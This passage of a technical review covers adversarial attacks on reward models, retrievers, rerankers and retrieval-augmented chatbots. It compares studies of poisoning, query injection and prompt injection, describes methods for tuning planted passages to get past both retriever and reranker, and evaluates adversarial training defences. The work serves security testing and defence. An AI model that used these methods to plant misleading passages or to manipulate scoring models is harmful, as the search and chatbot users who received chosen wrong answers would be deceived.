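For reward models, Bukharin and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if a trusted "gold" judge preferred the other response to the attacker's. In their synthetic tests the judge was another reward model, and they found that two similar responses could meet this condition by chance. They therefore added a stricter criterion that required the attacked model to score the attacker's response above average and the judge to score it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. TextFooler, a synonym attack with 50 attempts per prompt, succeeded on 18.8% of test prompts under the looser criterion and on none under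 the stricter one. The team's own trained attacker succeeded on every prompt under both.

The stricter criterion is good at finding serious failures, but it would reject real errors in which the response is only moderately bad. The gold judge in these tests was the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model, which itself tends to overrate long responses with nonsense in the middle. A judge with the same weakness as the target would accept the bad response, so a successful attack would not be counted.

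On RewardBench 2, a tester can often repeat the check that produced the label in the first place:

| Type of prompt | How Malik and colleagues set the labels | An edit that could make a rejected response better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precise instructions | A program tested a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | Removing the forbidden letters |
| Mathematics | Majority vote on the answer, then a manual check | Changing a digit so that the answer is right |
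| Factuality | Two language models had to agree on whether the response was accurate | Replacing a false detail with a true one |
| Safety | A rubric, a language model and a manual check | Turning compliance into a refusal |
| Focus | Rejected responses answered a slightly altered prompt | Bringing the response back to the original prompt |

The program that checks precise instructions can run on every edited response. Even garbled text needs this check, because random character edits could easily make a response comply by removing a forbidden letter, though the response may be worse in every other way. The other checks depend partly on language models, which an attack may also fool, so a sample still needs the blind human review described earlier.

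The sample should also include unedited pairs, because people disagree with some labels even before an attack. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) notes that such checks have no standard settings and that the results depend on the instructions and on how strict the reviewers are. It therefore recommends applying the same check to every attack under comparison. A comparison between roles should likewise use the same instructions and sample sizes, and report results separately for each combination of attack and role.

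For example, suppose reviewers look at 50 of the 298 successful MLM attacks on the reward model and find that the chosen response is still better in 40 of them. The corrected success rate is then $0.993\times0.8$, or about 79%, with a margin of error from roughly 69% to 90%. This may underestimate how many responses an attacker could exploit, because each search stopped at its first success. If that edit happened to improve the response, further searching might have found one that didn't. Where an automatic check exists, it is better to run it during the search and continue until the edited response outscores the chosen one but is still worse.

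### What to report

A report should give enough detail for someone else to repeat the test on another model and know which differences matter. The table gives the main entries for one of Tamber and colleagues' results, MLM swaps on the reward model that had no adversarial training.

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Model | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a linear scoring layer, trained on two preference datasets |
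| Texts | Three rejected responses to each of 100 RewardBench 2 prompts |
| Filter | No prompts on which any evaluated model already preferred a rejected response |
| Attacker's access | Scores only, with ModernBERT-large proposing the swaps |
| Criterion | The edited response outscores the one chosen response |
| Budget | 16 versions kept, 16 edits tried on each, up to 512 steps |
| Success rate | 298 of 300 responses |
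| Average steps | 48.6 with failures counted as 512, about 45 without them |
| Success at smaller budgets | Not reported |
| Share of each text changed | Not reported |
| Check that the chosen response is still better | Not reported |
| Variation between training runs | Not reported |

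## Attack texts that must pass both a retriever and a reranker

The success rates so far come from attacks on one model at a time. A search engine runs its models in sequence, so the reranker scores a planted passage only if the retriever returns it. Studies differ on how much protection the reranker adds. In one, adding a reranker cut an attack's success rate from 86% to 3%. In another, an inserted query succeeded about thirty times as often against a reranker as against a retriever.

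### Two conditions for one text

Suppose the retriever passes on its top $J$ passages and the reranker keeps the best $K$ of them. A planted passage $p$ reaches the end if

$$\text{rank}_{\text{retriever}}(p)\le J\quad\text{and}\quad \text{rank}_{\text{reranker}}(p)\le K$$

With $J=100$ and $K=5$, a passage that the retriever ranks 60th can still succeed if the reranker moves it up to fourth, but one that the retriever ranks 101st fails, however highly the reranker would have scored it.

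Without a reranker, the system keeps the retriever's top $K$ texts. With one, an attack text only has to reach the retriever's top 100, but it must then also reach the reranker's top $K$. A reranker can therefore, in principle, help an attack as well as hinder it.

An attack built for only one of the two models often fails against the other. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks against Dense Retrieval Models* (2023) tested a retriever on texts from two attacks on rerankers, one that swaps words for synonyms and one that adds short trigger phrases. 38.6% of these texts didn't make the retriever's shortlist. *SentAttack* (2026) points out that a failure at retrieval ends the whole attack.

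Most recent tests add a third stage, in which a chatbot answers the question using the passages that pass the first two. This setup is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and an attack on it usually aims for a particular wrong answer. *Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search* (2026) plots results from Yin and colleagues, who followed 200 attempts through all three stages. One attack's success rate fell across the stages from 98.5% to 59.0% with a dense retriever, and from 91.0% to 48.0% with the keyword method BM25.

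### Adding a reranker to existing attacks

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, tested six earlier attacks with and without a reranker. They planted five texts for each of 500 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. Contriever retrieved 100 passages, the reranker MiniLM kept five, and a Llama 3 chatbot answered from those. An attack succeeded if the chosen wrong answer appeared in the first sentence of the reply.

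The table also shows the average number of planted texts among the final five passages. These averages are derived from the F-scores that Yang and colleagues report, because with five planted texts and five places, the F-score equals the share of places filled by planted texts.

| Attack | Success without reranker | Success with MiniLM | Planted texts in final five, without | Planted texts in final five, with |
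| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection (instructions to the chatbot) | 67.2% | 2.4% | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Plain disinformation | 37.0% | 27.6% | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 72.6% | 34.8% | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 44.2% | 15.8% | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 85.8% | 3.0% | 4.7 | 0.1 |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 85.0% | 27.2% | 4.5 | 0.8 |

Black-box PoisonedRAG puts the target question in front of a passage that supports the wrong answer. The white-box version uses a prefix tuned to the retriever instead. CorruptRAG-AS presents the right answer as outdated, and CorruptRAG-AK is a more fluent version that a language model writes. A language model also writes the plain disinformation, but it isn't designed to rank well.

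Without a reranker, all the planted texts except the disinformation took most of the five places, so they must usually have been in the top 100 as well. The reranker therefore caused nearly all of their losses. Prompt injection still scored 2.4% when almost none of its texts reached the chatbot, which suggests that the chatbot gives the chosen wrong answer about that often without seeing a planted text. CorruptRAG-AS scored barely higher. A second reranker, ELECTRA, gave similar results.

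Adding a reranker reduced the success of plain disinformation the least. On another dataset, MS MARCO, a collection of Bing queries and web passages, it raised the success rate from 13.8% of questions to 25.2% with MiniLM and 21.8% with ELECTRA. The retriever had ranked many of these texts too low for the final five but high enough for the shortlist, and the reranker moved some of them up. A developer who adds a reranker for protection should therefore also test it on fluent false passages that contain no tricks.

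### An attack designed for the reranker

Yang and colleagues then built their own attack, P³A, for systems with a reranker. A language model writes fluent passages that support the wrong answer, and each passage starts with the question. A search then edits about 1% of the characters to raise the reranker's score. The search requires access to the reranker's parameters but not the retriever's.

On Natural Questions with MiniLM, P³A succeeded for 72.2% of questions, about twice the rate of the best earlier attack. With one planted text per question instead of five, it succeeded for 58.6%.

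Most of this gain came from the writing, since the same passages succeeded for 63.0% of questions without any character edits. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the edits made almost no difference (73.2% without them and 72.8% with them). Character edits can help more when the reranker scores a text poorly. When Yang and colleagues applied the character search to CorruptRAG-AS, its success rose from 3.0% to 42.4%, although the search had to change about 5% of the text.

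Yang and colleagues also gave passages edited for one reranker to the other, and they describe the transfer as strong. Comparing the results with those for unedited passages suggests otherwise. These are the success rates on MS MARCO:

| Passages | Tested on MiniLM | Tested on ELECTRA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No character edits | 40.6% | 51.2% |
| Edited for the same reranker | 53.0% | 58.2% |
| Edited for the other reranker | 39.4% | 51.4% |

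Edits made for the other reranker added nothing. The passages transferred because they were fluent and on topic, just as RefineRAG's passages mostly succeeded without their word swaps. Tests of transfer between rerankers should always include the unedited text, to separate the effect of the original writing from that of the search for edits.

### Three possible causes of the drop

Yang and colleagues attribute the earlier attacks' losses to the reranker processing the question and passage together, which gives it a better chance than a retriever of detecting that an inserted question doesn't fit the text around it. This explanation is plausible, but their rerankers differed from ordinary ones in two other ways.

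One difference is that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned each reranker on 1,000 further questions from the same dataset. For each question, the reranker learned to give a high score to the relevant passages and a low score to ten irrelevant ones that the retriever had found. None of these passages was adversarial. But an irrelevant passage that a retriever ranks highly often shares many words with the question, so this training may teach a reranker to rely less on shared words.

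The input also differs, because Yang and colleagues appended the target question to every candidate before reranking. If the question is "how long does cooked rice keep in the fridge", a genuine page from a food-safety agency now contains that question too, so a planted text no longer gains much by repeating it. Yang and colleagues write that this step largely neutralises attacks that depend on an embedded question.

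The experiments don't change these features one at a time, so they can't show how much of the drop comes from reading the two texts jointly. The results are fairly consistent with the appended question being the cause. Disinformation, which doesn't rely on repeating the question, lost little. Prompt injection, whose text has little besides the question to make it relevant, fell to almost nothing. P³A's passages also start with the question and did well, so the rerankers weren't penalising every text with a question at the top. However, a reranker that detects poorly fitting text would produce much the same pattern.

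### An inserted query on each model alone

Tamber and Lin's experiments suggest the opposite. For each of 97 queries, they took five random passages and inserted the query once. They counted how often the passage ranked first or, for GPT-4o, received the top relevance score of 3. They did not fine-tune any of these models for the test or append the query to the competing passages.

| Model | Role | Query at the start | In the middle | At the end |
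| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BGE-base | Retriever | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| E5, unsupervised | Retriever | 6.8% | 0.2% | 22.1% |
| MiniLM | Reranker | 13.0% | 5.6% | 2.3% |
| MonoT5-base | Reranker | 7.6% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | Relevance judge | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the query at the start, the retriever BGE-base ranked 2 of the 485 random passages first, while MiniLM, which reads the query and passage jointly, ranked 63 first. Joint reading is therefore not enough to make a model resistant. GPT-4o also reads them jointly, but inserting the query never worked on it. What a model has learned must matter too, and GPT-4o is much larger than MiniLM and was trained very differently.

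GPT-4o gave a perfect score to 53.2% of relevant passages when an unrelated sentence was added at the start, and to just over 30% when the sentence was in the middle or at the end. The rate was 100% when the sentence was at the start of relevant passages of about 200 words that GPT-4o had written itself. A search engine that used GPT-4o as its final filter would probably reject a passage about tyres with the rice question pasted into it, but might accept good advice on storing rice with a tyre advertisement at the top.

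The ranking of models also depends on the attack's settings. When the starting text was a list of random words and the query appeared three times, BGE-base ranked the resulting text first in 43.5% of cases, and MiniLM did so in 20.2%. Even with only one copy of the query, placed at the end, the unsupervised E5 retriever did worse than MiniLM.

### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the gap between BGE-base and MiniLM arises because BGE-base searched the full collection, while MiniLM sorted only BM25's top 100. Adding competing passages cannot improve a passage's rank, so MiniLM's 13.0% is an upper bound for the full collection, and BGE-base's 0.4% is a lower bound for BM25's list. Tamber and Lin could rank the same 100 passages with BGE-base using very little compute, which would show how much of the gap remains.

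Tamber and Lin also gave the altered passages directly to MiniLM, without checking whether a retriever would have shortlisted them, so the 13.0% is not a success rate for a two-stage system. In the study by Yang and colleagues, every planted text first had to enter Contriever's top 100, and the reranker then compared it with passages Contriever had found.

The size and quality of this shortlist affect how often attacks succeed. When Yang and colleagues increased the shortlist from 40 passages to 100, the success of their unedited passages on MS MARCO fell from 55.4% to 40.6%, presumably because MiniLM had more genuine passages to choose from. Changing the retriever made an even larger difference to some older attacks. On HotpotQA with MiniLM, prompt injection succeeded for 10.4% of questions when Contriever made the shortlist and 64.0% when ANCE did. This may be because ANCE found fewer good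 passages, so the reranker had few to rank above the planted texts.

The choice of retriever may also explain why the attacks did so well before Yang and colleagues added a reranker. Contriever was trained without human relevance judgments, as was the unsupervised E5 model, the retriever most easily fooled by a single inserted query in Tamber and Lin's tests. Replacing Contriever's ranking with that of a fine-tuned reranker could then look like a large improvement, even if rerankers in general are no more resistant than retrievers. If Yang and colleagues had started from BGE-base, the attacks might have succeeded less often before reranking, leaving a smaller drop for the reranker to produce.

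The planted texts also differed. Tamber and Lin mostly used random passages, which contain no answer, while most of the texts in Yang and colleagues' experiments state a false answer to the question. Retrievers and rerankers aren't designed to check facts, so a high rank for such a text isn't always a ranking error in the sense used by Tamber and colleagues. A human assessor who judged only relevance might also rank it highly.

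One of Tamber and Lin's experiments comes closer to this case. They inserted the query at the start of passages that a model had ranked fifth, which were usually already on topic. The passage moved to first place in 54.6% of cases on the retriever BGE-large and 71.1% on the reranker MonoT5-large. With random passages, the rates were 0% and 4.5%. An inserted query therefore helps most when the rest of the text is already relevant, and the reranker was again easier to fool than the retriever.

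Training data may explain some of the remaining disagreement. MonoT5-large was trained on MS MARCO, and on MS MARCO queries it ranked a random passage first in 4.5% of cases when the passage began with the query. On FiQA, a set of financial questions, it did so in 74.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for BGE-large. This suggests that rerankers can be much weaker on unfamiliar topics, so in-domain fine-tuning may explain part of the resistance that Yang and colleagues observed. But BM25's shortlist for FiQA may also contain fewer good competitors, which would make it easier to rank first.

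The two studies are therefore compatible. Yang and colleagues show that when all the candidates contain the question, a fine-tuned reranker removes most of the advantage of several older attacks. Tamber and Lin show that ordinary rerankers can be very sensitive to an inserted query. Neither result supports the claim that rerankers generally resist attacks on retrievers.

### Separating the causes

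A fairly small experiment could separate the three possible causes. The tester would keep the planted texts and Contriever's shortlist of 100 passages fixed, then compare these conditions:

1. The original reranker and the fine-tuned one, both without the appended question. The difference shows the effect of in-domain training.
2. The same two rerankers with the question appended to every candidate. This shows the effect of the changed input.
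3. A retriever that scores the same 100 passages, with and without the appended question. If the planted texts lose as much ground here as with the reranker, joint reading isn't needed to explain the drop.

To make the last comparison fair, the tester should also fine-tune the retriever on the same 1,000 questions. Otherwise, the effect of the reranker's extra training could be mistaken for an effect of its architecture. Appending an unrelated question of similar length would also help, because the extra words alone could change scores.

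Appending the question doesn't make the candidates fully equal, because a planted text that already contains the question now contains it twice, while a genuine passage usually contains it once. In Tamber and Lin's tests, a second copy at the start of a random passage raised the success rate from 13.0% to 21.9% on MiniLM and from 0.4% to 9.3% on BGE-base. The tester could remove this imbalance by instead deleting exact copies of the question from every candidate, but an attacker could get around that by slightly rewording the question.

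### Searching with both scores

A search for one text that satisfies two models can use both models' scores. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) did this for an attack originally designed for a retriever alone. The attack starts from the passage that the retriever ranks first and edits its tokens so that it stays close to the query and reads naturally. A language model then adds a sentence containing the false claim. Without the token edits, only 38.2% of the planted texts stayed in the retriever's top ten after this sentence was added.

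With the edits, the planted text reached the top ten for 84.6% of queries. A MiniLM reranker reduced this to 73.2%, and two larger rerankers reduced it to 68.9% and 68.4%. These losses are much smaller than those of PoisonedRAG or CorruptRAG in Yang and colleagues' tests. Qian describes neither in-domain fine-tuning nor an appended question, and the attack starts from a relevant passage. Each of these could help explain the difference.

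Qian then added the reranker's score to the search objective. For a query $q$ and passage $p$, the search maximised

$$\lambda_1\,s(q,p)+\lambda_2\,f(q,p)-\lambda_3\max\bigl(0,\text{PPL}(p)-50\bigr)$$

where $s$ is the retriever's score, $f$ is the reranker's score and PPL is the text's perplexity. The last term penalises text that a small language model finds too unexpected. With this objective, the planted text stayed in the top ten after MiniLM reranking for 79.4% of queries, so the search recovered a little over half of the loss. The time needed per text rose from 15 minutes to 42.

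This case still favours the attacker, because the search used the same kind of reranker as the system under attack. Qian did not try the new texts on the larger rerankers. P³A's character edits didn't transfer from one reranker to another, so these texts may not either.

The weights in a combined objective can also make a search miss the better attack. Suppose a passage needs a retriever score of 0.65 to make the shortlist. Text A scores 0.80 with the retriever and 2 with the reranker, while text B scores 0.70 and 6. Text B is the better attack because both texts make the shortlist and the reranker scores B higher. A search that gives the retriever's score too much weight would choose A. Before concluding that a system is robust, the tester should try several weights, or maximise the reranker's score among texts that make the shortlist.

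### Texts built for a reranker and tested on an embedding model

*Led to Mislead* provides some evidence in the opposite direction, from a reranker to the kind of model used for retrieval. Its method, CRAFT, trains language models to write a sentence that moves a document up the ranking when added to it. The training signal came from a MiniLM reranker. The paper then tests the finished documents on other models, including the retriever Qwen3-Embedding.

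The texts also worked on the embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding, but less well. For MS MARCO documents that MiniLM had ranked between 51st and 100th, the better version of CRAFT got 44.5% into MiniLM's top ten and 27.6% into Qwen3-Embedding's. For documents from the bottom of MiniLM's list of 1,000, the figures were 22.2% and 4.6%. Trigger words chosen with gradients, as in *BERT Rankers are Brittle*, did much worse on both models, getting 12.9% of the documents ranked between 51st and 100th into MiniLM's top ten and 6.2% into Qwen3-Embedding's.

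However, Qwen3-Embedding only re-sorted the 1,000 documents that BM25 had ranked highest in this test, so it acted as a reranker, although it is built as a retriever. The attack's success rates against it are upper limits for a search of all 8.8 million passages, where other documents could rank above the altered one. The result shows that a sentence written for a reranker can raise the score an embedding model gives a document, but not how often that document would enter a real shortlist.

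### Measuring a whole pipeline

A tester can't tell from a single success rate for the whole system which model stopped an attack. For each planted text, the tester should record its rank in the full collection, its rank after reranking, and whether it reached the final set. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) measures each stage separately in this way. If 90% of texts enter the shortlist and 45% reach the final set, the reranker stopped half of the texts it scored.

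The tester should also run the reranker on the texts that missed the shortlist. If it would have ranked most of them first, the system depends entirely on its retriever to block these attacks, and changing the retriever or lengthening the shortlist could expose the reranker's weakness.

Many RAG systems split long documents into chunks before the retriever processes them, and this can matter as much as the choice of models. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that existing attacks were highly sensitive to both the chunk size and the reranker. For example, a split could put an inserted question in one chunk and the false claim in the next, so that the retriever finds a harmless chunk. Nie and colleagues regained much of the lost success with a search that accounted for the retriever, the reranker and the chunk boundaries together. Tests on whole passages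 can therefore overstate the risk from an older attack, and an attack's failure at one chunk size is weak evidence that it will fail at another.

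## Training each model on attacks borrowed from the others

Developers can use a successful attack for adversarial training, which means showing the model altered texts and penalising it for scoring them too highly. Search researchers have mostly done this with synonym swaps, and chatbot researchers with GCG or changes to embeddings. Tamber and colleagues trained all three kinds of scoring model on a shared set of attacks, then tested whether training against one attack also protected a model from the others.

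### A penalty for altered text

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described adversarial training for image classifiers as two nested problems:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input with correct label $y$, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\mathcal S$ is the set of changes an attacker may make. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is training. If the loss on an input is small for every change in $\mathcal S$, no permitted attack on that input can succeed.

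For text, finding the worst change takes a long search. Running a full beam search on every training text would be far too slow, so Tamber and colleagues altered each text in a single step, with a character or word edit, a HotFlip swap or an injected sentence. They then added a penalty to the base loss:

$$w\cdot\max\bigl(0,\;s(\tilde t)-s(t)\bigr)^2$$

Here $s(t)$ is the score of the original text, $s(\tilde t)$ is the score of the altered copy, and the weight $w$ sets the strength of the training.

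Suppose a reward model gives the polite landlord email 3.0 and the five-paragraph complaint 1.0, so the base loss is 0.13. A typing error raises the complaint's score to 1.6. With $w=0.5$, the medium setting for character edits on reward models, the penalty is $0.5\times0.6^2=0.18$, and the total loss is 0.31. If the typing error had lowered the score, the penalty would have been zero. Because the rise is squared, doubling it to 1.2 would quadruple the penalty.

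The retriever needs a much larger weight because cosines change so little. Its medium weight for character edits was $2^{16}$, or 65,536, so an edit that raises the cosine by only 0.002 adds a penalty of 0.26.

Query injection needs a different comparison because adding the query to a passage may reasonably raise its score a little. Tamber and colleagues injected the query only into irrelevant passages $t^-$ and compared the result with the relevant passage $t^+$:

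$$w\cdot\max\bigl(0,\;s(\tilde t^-)-s(t^+)\bigr)^2$$

For example, adding the rice question might raise the tyre passage's cosine from 0.40 to 0.65. If the food-storage passage scores 0.70, there is no penalty. If the tyre passage instead reaches 0.73, the penalty is $1{,}024\times0.03^2=0.92$ at the retriever's medium weight.

### Changing embeddings instead of words

Projected gradient descent (PGD) adds a small shift $\delta$ to the token embeddings. In the version that Tamber and colleagues used, each training step works as follows:

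1. Choose a random shift of length at most $\varepsilon$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings, and move the shift in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the shift is now longer than $\varepsilon$, shrink it to that length. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, a shift of $(0.6,0.8)$ becomes $(0.3,0.4)$.
4. Train on the sum of the ordinary loss and the loss with the shifted embeddings.

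The shifted embeddings usually match no real words. The shift can also harm the model in ways that the penalty on altered text doesn't cover, such as lowering the relevant passage's score. Lupart and Clinchant (2023) had already tried a related one-step method on search models in *A Study on FGSM Adversarial Training for Neural Retrieval*. According to Tamber and colleagues, they were trying to improve search results, not resistance to attacks.

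Mądry and colleagues took several gradient steps per image and found that the loss levelled off quickly. Using only one step saves time, but *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022, listed in Five AI's *Research Publications*) discusses image classifiers that suddenly become vulnerable to multi-step attacks during one-step training. Starting from a random shift, as Tamber and colleagues did, helps when the attack's shifts are small but can fail when they are larger. A developer who trains with one-step PGD should therefore also test the model against a multi-step version.

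Paraphrase training uses a language model to rewrite each passage or response, with no attack involved. The penalty is $w\,(s(\hat t)-s(t))^2$, where $\hat t$ is the paraphrase of $t$. Unlike the penalty for altered text, this penalty applies whether the score rises or falls.

### Measuring whether protection carries over

Tamber and colleagues trained each model with each method at three strengths, set by $w$ or, for PGD, by $\varepsilon$. The medium strength was the value with the lowest loss on held-out data. They chose low and high strengths that differed from the medium by at least a factor of two where possible, while aiming to keep the held-out loss below that of the model trained without adversarial training.

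For each query or prompt, they then calculated the Spearman correlation between training strength and robustness, counting the model without adversarial training as strength zero. They measured robustness by how many edits a perturbation attack needed to succeed and by how rarely injection attacks succeeded. The correlation uses only the order of the values. It is 1 if robustness rises with every increase in strength, −1 if it always falls, and near 0 if it has no consistent direction.

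The paper reports 70 of these correlations. If no method had any effect, testing each at the 5% level would still produce three or four apparently significant results on average. Tamber and colleagues therefore used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter standard when there are many tests.

The table shows the correlations, with signs reversed where necessary so that a positive number always means that stronger training made the model more robust.

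| Model and attack | Trained on character edits | HotFlip | Injection | PGD | Paraphrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retriever: character edits | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Retriever: HotFlip | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Retriever: MLM swaps | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Retriever: sentence injection | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Retriever: query injection | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
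| Reranker: character edits | 0.94 | 0.59 | −0.20 | 0.68 | −0.18 |
| Reranker: HotFlip | 0.81 | 0.75 | −0.06 | 0.38 | −0.24 |
| Reranker: MLM swaps | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Reranker: sentence injection | −0.32 | −0.05 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Reranker: query injection | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.48 | −0.20 | 0.07 |
| Reward model: character edits | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Reward model: HotFlip | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
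| Reward model: MLM swaps | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Reward model: sentence injection | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | −0.07 | 0.03 |

A high correlation doesn't necessarily mean strong protection. The strength of HotFlip training correlates similarly with robustness to HotFlip on the retriever (0.81) and the reward model (0.87). But as training strength increased, the average number of steps rose from 94 to 382 on the reward model and only from 16 to 22 on the retriever.

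### Which protection carried over

Training on character and word edits helped against HotFlip in all three roles, with correlations of 0.87, 0.81 and 0.86. This is probably because both attacks produce garbled text, so a model that learns not to reward one kind of garbling also resists the other. The training helped less against MLM swaps, which are more readable.

The protection from training on HotFlip varied more between models. Against character edits, it protected the reward model about as well as training on those edits did, but it helped the retriever much less. A developer who can use only one kind of perturbation training should probably choose character edits.

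None of the perturbation methods reliably helped against injection. On the reranker, the low setting for character edits raised the success rate of sentence injection from 21.1% to 28.9%. The highest PGD setting raised the success rate of query injection from 3.08% to 4.86%. PGD helped the retriever slightly against sentence injection, reducing the success rate from 31.2% to 27.0%.

Training directly on injection worked much better. At medium strength, it cut the success rate of sentence injection to 10.2% on the retriever, 0.20% on the reranker and 0.03% on the reward model. The test sentences differed from the training sentences, so the models hadn't simply memorised them. The reward model's correlation of 0.42 looks low beside this result, probably because injection rarely worked on that model to begin with, which left no room for improvement on many prompts.

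### Why injection training helped only the reward model against edits

Injection training also made the reward model more robust to character edits, HotFlip and MLM swaps, with correlations of 0.64, 0.46 and 0.43 respectively. The reranker's correlations were −0.20, −0.06 and 0.03. At medium strength, the number of steps HotFlip needed rose from 94 to 142 on the reward model but fell from 62 to 52 on the reranker.

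The models may have learned different things from injected sentences. A reward model judges the quality of a whole response, so a penalty for stray sentences may teach it to give lower scores to incoherent text in general, including text garbled by an attack. A reranker judges relevance, and could reduce the penalty by giving less credit to off-topic text. That wouldn't help against a perturbation attack, which adds words related to the query.

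But the reranker trained on both sentence and query injection, while the reward model trained only on sentence injection. The models also differed in family, size and training data, as they did in the comparison of base results.

Another possibility is that almost any extra training signal helped this reward model. At medium strength, all five methods increased the average number of steps for all three perturbation attacks. Even paraphrase training, which Tamber and colleagues judged too weak to include in their combined method, produced about half the gain of injection training on each attack. The model without adversarial training may have come from an unusually weak run, or the extra losses may have reduced overfitting. In either case, part of the protection that seems to carry over from injection training would have nothing to do with injected text.

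The study doesn't show which explanation is right. A developer could test this by training a reranker and a reward model from the same Qwen3 checkpoint, with sentence injection as the only attack, and repeating the training with several random seeds. If the difference remained, the model's role would be a much more likely cause. Adding prompt injection to the reward model's training would then show whether it removes the benefit.

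### Combining the methods

Tamber and colleagues also combined character edits, HotFlip, injection and PGD. They applied PGD to every text but, to save computing time, used only one of the other three alterations on each text, chosen at random. They doubled the penalty weights because PGD adds a second copy of the base loss, which would otherwise reduce the penalties' relative weight.

The table shows the results at medium strength. Average steps count each failed search as 512.

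| Attack | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Character edits | 93.5%, 163 steps | 80.8%, 273 steps | 62.7%, 276 steps |
| HotFlip | 100%, 24 steps | 94.5%, 151 steps | 64.7%, 272 steps |
| MLM swaps | 100%, 44 steps | 92.4%, 116 steps | 97.0%, 83 steps |
| Sentence injection | 10.4% | 0.32% | 0.03% |
| Query injection | 1.28% | 0.03% | not run |

Character edits needed two to three times as many steps as before in every role. HotFlip needed nearly three times as many on the reward model but only one and a half times as many on the retriever. The gains against MLM swaps, which weren't part of the training, were smaller, at 30% to 70%.

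Several attacks still succeeded most of the time. HotFlip and MLM swaps put every irrelevant passage in first place on the retriever, and MLM swaps worked on over 90% of texts for the reranker and reward model. Some MLM swaps may have succeeded by improving the text, but that can't explain the HotFlip results. These attacks could also try many texts, and a defence that doubles the number of edits needed may be enough against someone who can try only a few dozen. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* reports a similar problem for other language models. For every model studied, extra computing power used for attacks improved results faster than extra power used for adversarial training.

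The retriever's gains may be small partly because it has only 110 million parameters. Mądry and colleagues found that image classifiers needed much more capacity to resist strong attacks than to classify ordinary images. Training a larger retriever in the same way would test this explanation.

Training on one type of attack sometimes worked better than the combined method. The reranker trained only on HotFlip resisted it for 178 steps on average, compared with 151 for the combined model. Training only on character edits reduced those edits' success rate against the reranker to 75.6%, compared with 80.8% for the combined model, although the average number of steps was almost the same. Training only on injection worked slightly better against sentence injection for the retriever and reranker. The combined method applies only one of the three alterations to each text, so the model sees fewer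 examples of each.

Stronger specialised training widened the gap. At the highest training setting for character edits, those edits succeeded on only 30.2% of the reranker's passages, but MLM swaps still worked on 88.7%, and sentence injection succeeded slightly more often than before training. A developer who measured only character edits would have thought the model much safer than it was.

Making the models more robust reduced their accuracy little on average. Tamber and colleagues measured search quality with NDCG@10, which scores the order of the first ten results and has a maximum of 100. Combined training raised the average over 12 datasets from 57.0 to 57.7 for the retriever and from 61.5 to 62.4 for the reranker. Average accuracy on two preference benchmarks fell from 63.3% to 62.9% for the reward model but rose from 66.9% to 67.8% for a larger version with 8 billion parameters.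 Without repeated training runs, it is hard to know whether differences this small are real.

An average can also hide a large loss on one dataset. The highest PGD setting slightly raised the retriever's average, to 57.3, but its score on Natural Questions fell from 51.6 to 42.5, even though the training data included questions from that dataset. Developers should check the model's score on every dataset that resembles their own use.

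Combined training took about 20 hours on one H100 GPU for the retriever, 40 hours on four for the reranker and 9 hours on four for the reward model. The combined method is a sensible default for developers with enough compute, because single methods left large gaps in robustness. If one attack matters more than the rest, it may be worth training more heavily on that attack and then repeating all the tests.

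### Earlier defences for rerankers and retrievers

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, tried to protect rerankers without making them worse at ordinary search. They divided ranking errors under attack into those the model makes anyway and those that appear only when an attacker edits a document. Their loss has a term for each:

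$$\lambda L_{\text{nat}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{adv}}$$

$L_{\text{nat}}$ is an ordinary ranking loss. $L_{\text{adv}}$ measures how much the model's ranking of a list of documents changes after an attack edits some of them. It doesn't require relevance labels, because its target is the model's own ranking of the unedited list. The penalty on altered text used by Tamber and colleagues doesn't require labels either, but it compares each text only with its own altered copy.

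The attack replaced up to 20 words per passage with synonyms and counted as successful if the passage rose at all in the ranking. The table shows the results for a BERT reranker. MRR@10 measures how high the first relevant passage ranks within the top ten, with a maximum of 1.

| Training | Attack success | MRR@10 without an attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 92.1% | 0.383 |
| Copies with random synonyms | 63.2% | 0.371 |
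| Ordinary adversarial training | 55.1% | 0.374 |
| Perturbation-invariant training | 36.1% | 0.389 |

Comparing whole rankings clearly worked better here than just adding attacked documents to the training data. But training and testing used the same kind of synonym attack, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no other kind. The fall to 36.1% therefore can't show whether the reranker would resist HotFlip or an injected sentence. The success rates also aren't comparable with those of Tamber and colleagues, who required an edited passage to reach first place but allowed a much longer search.

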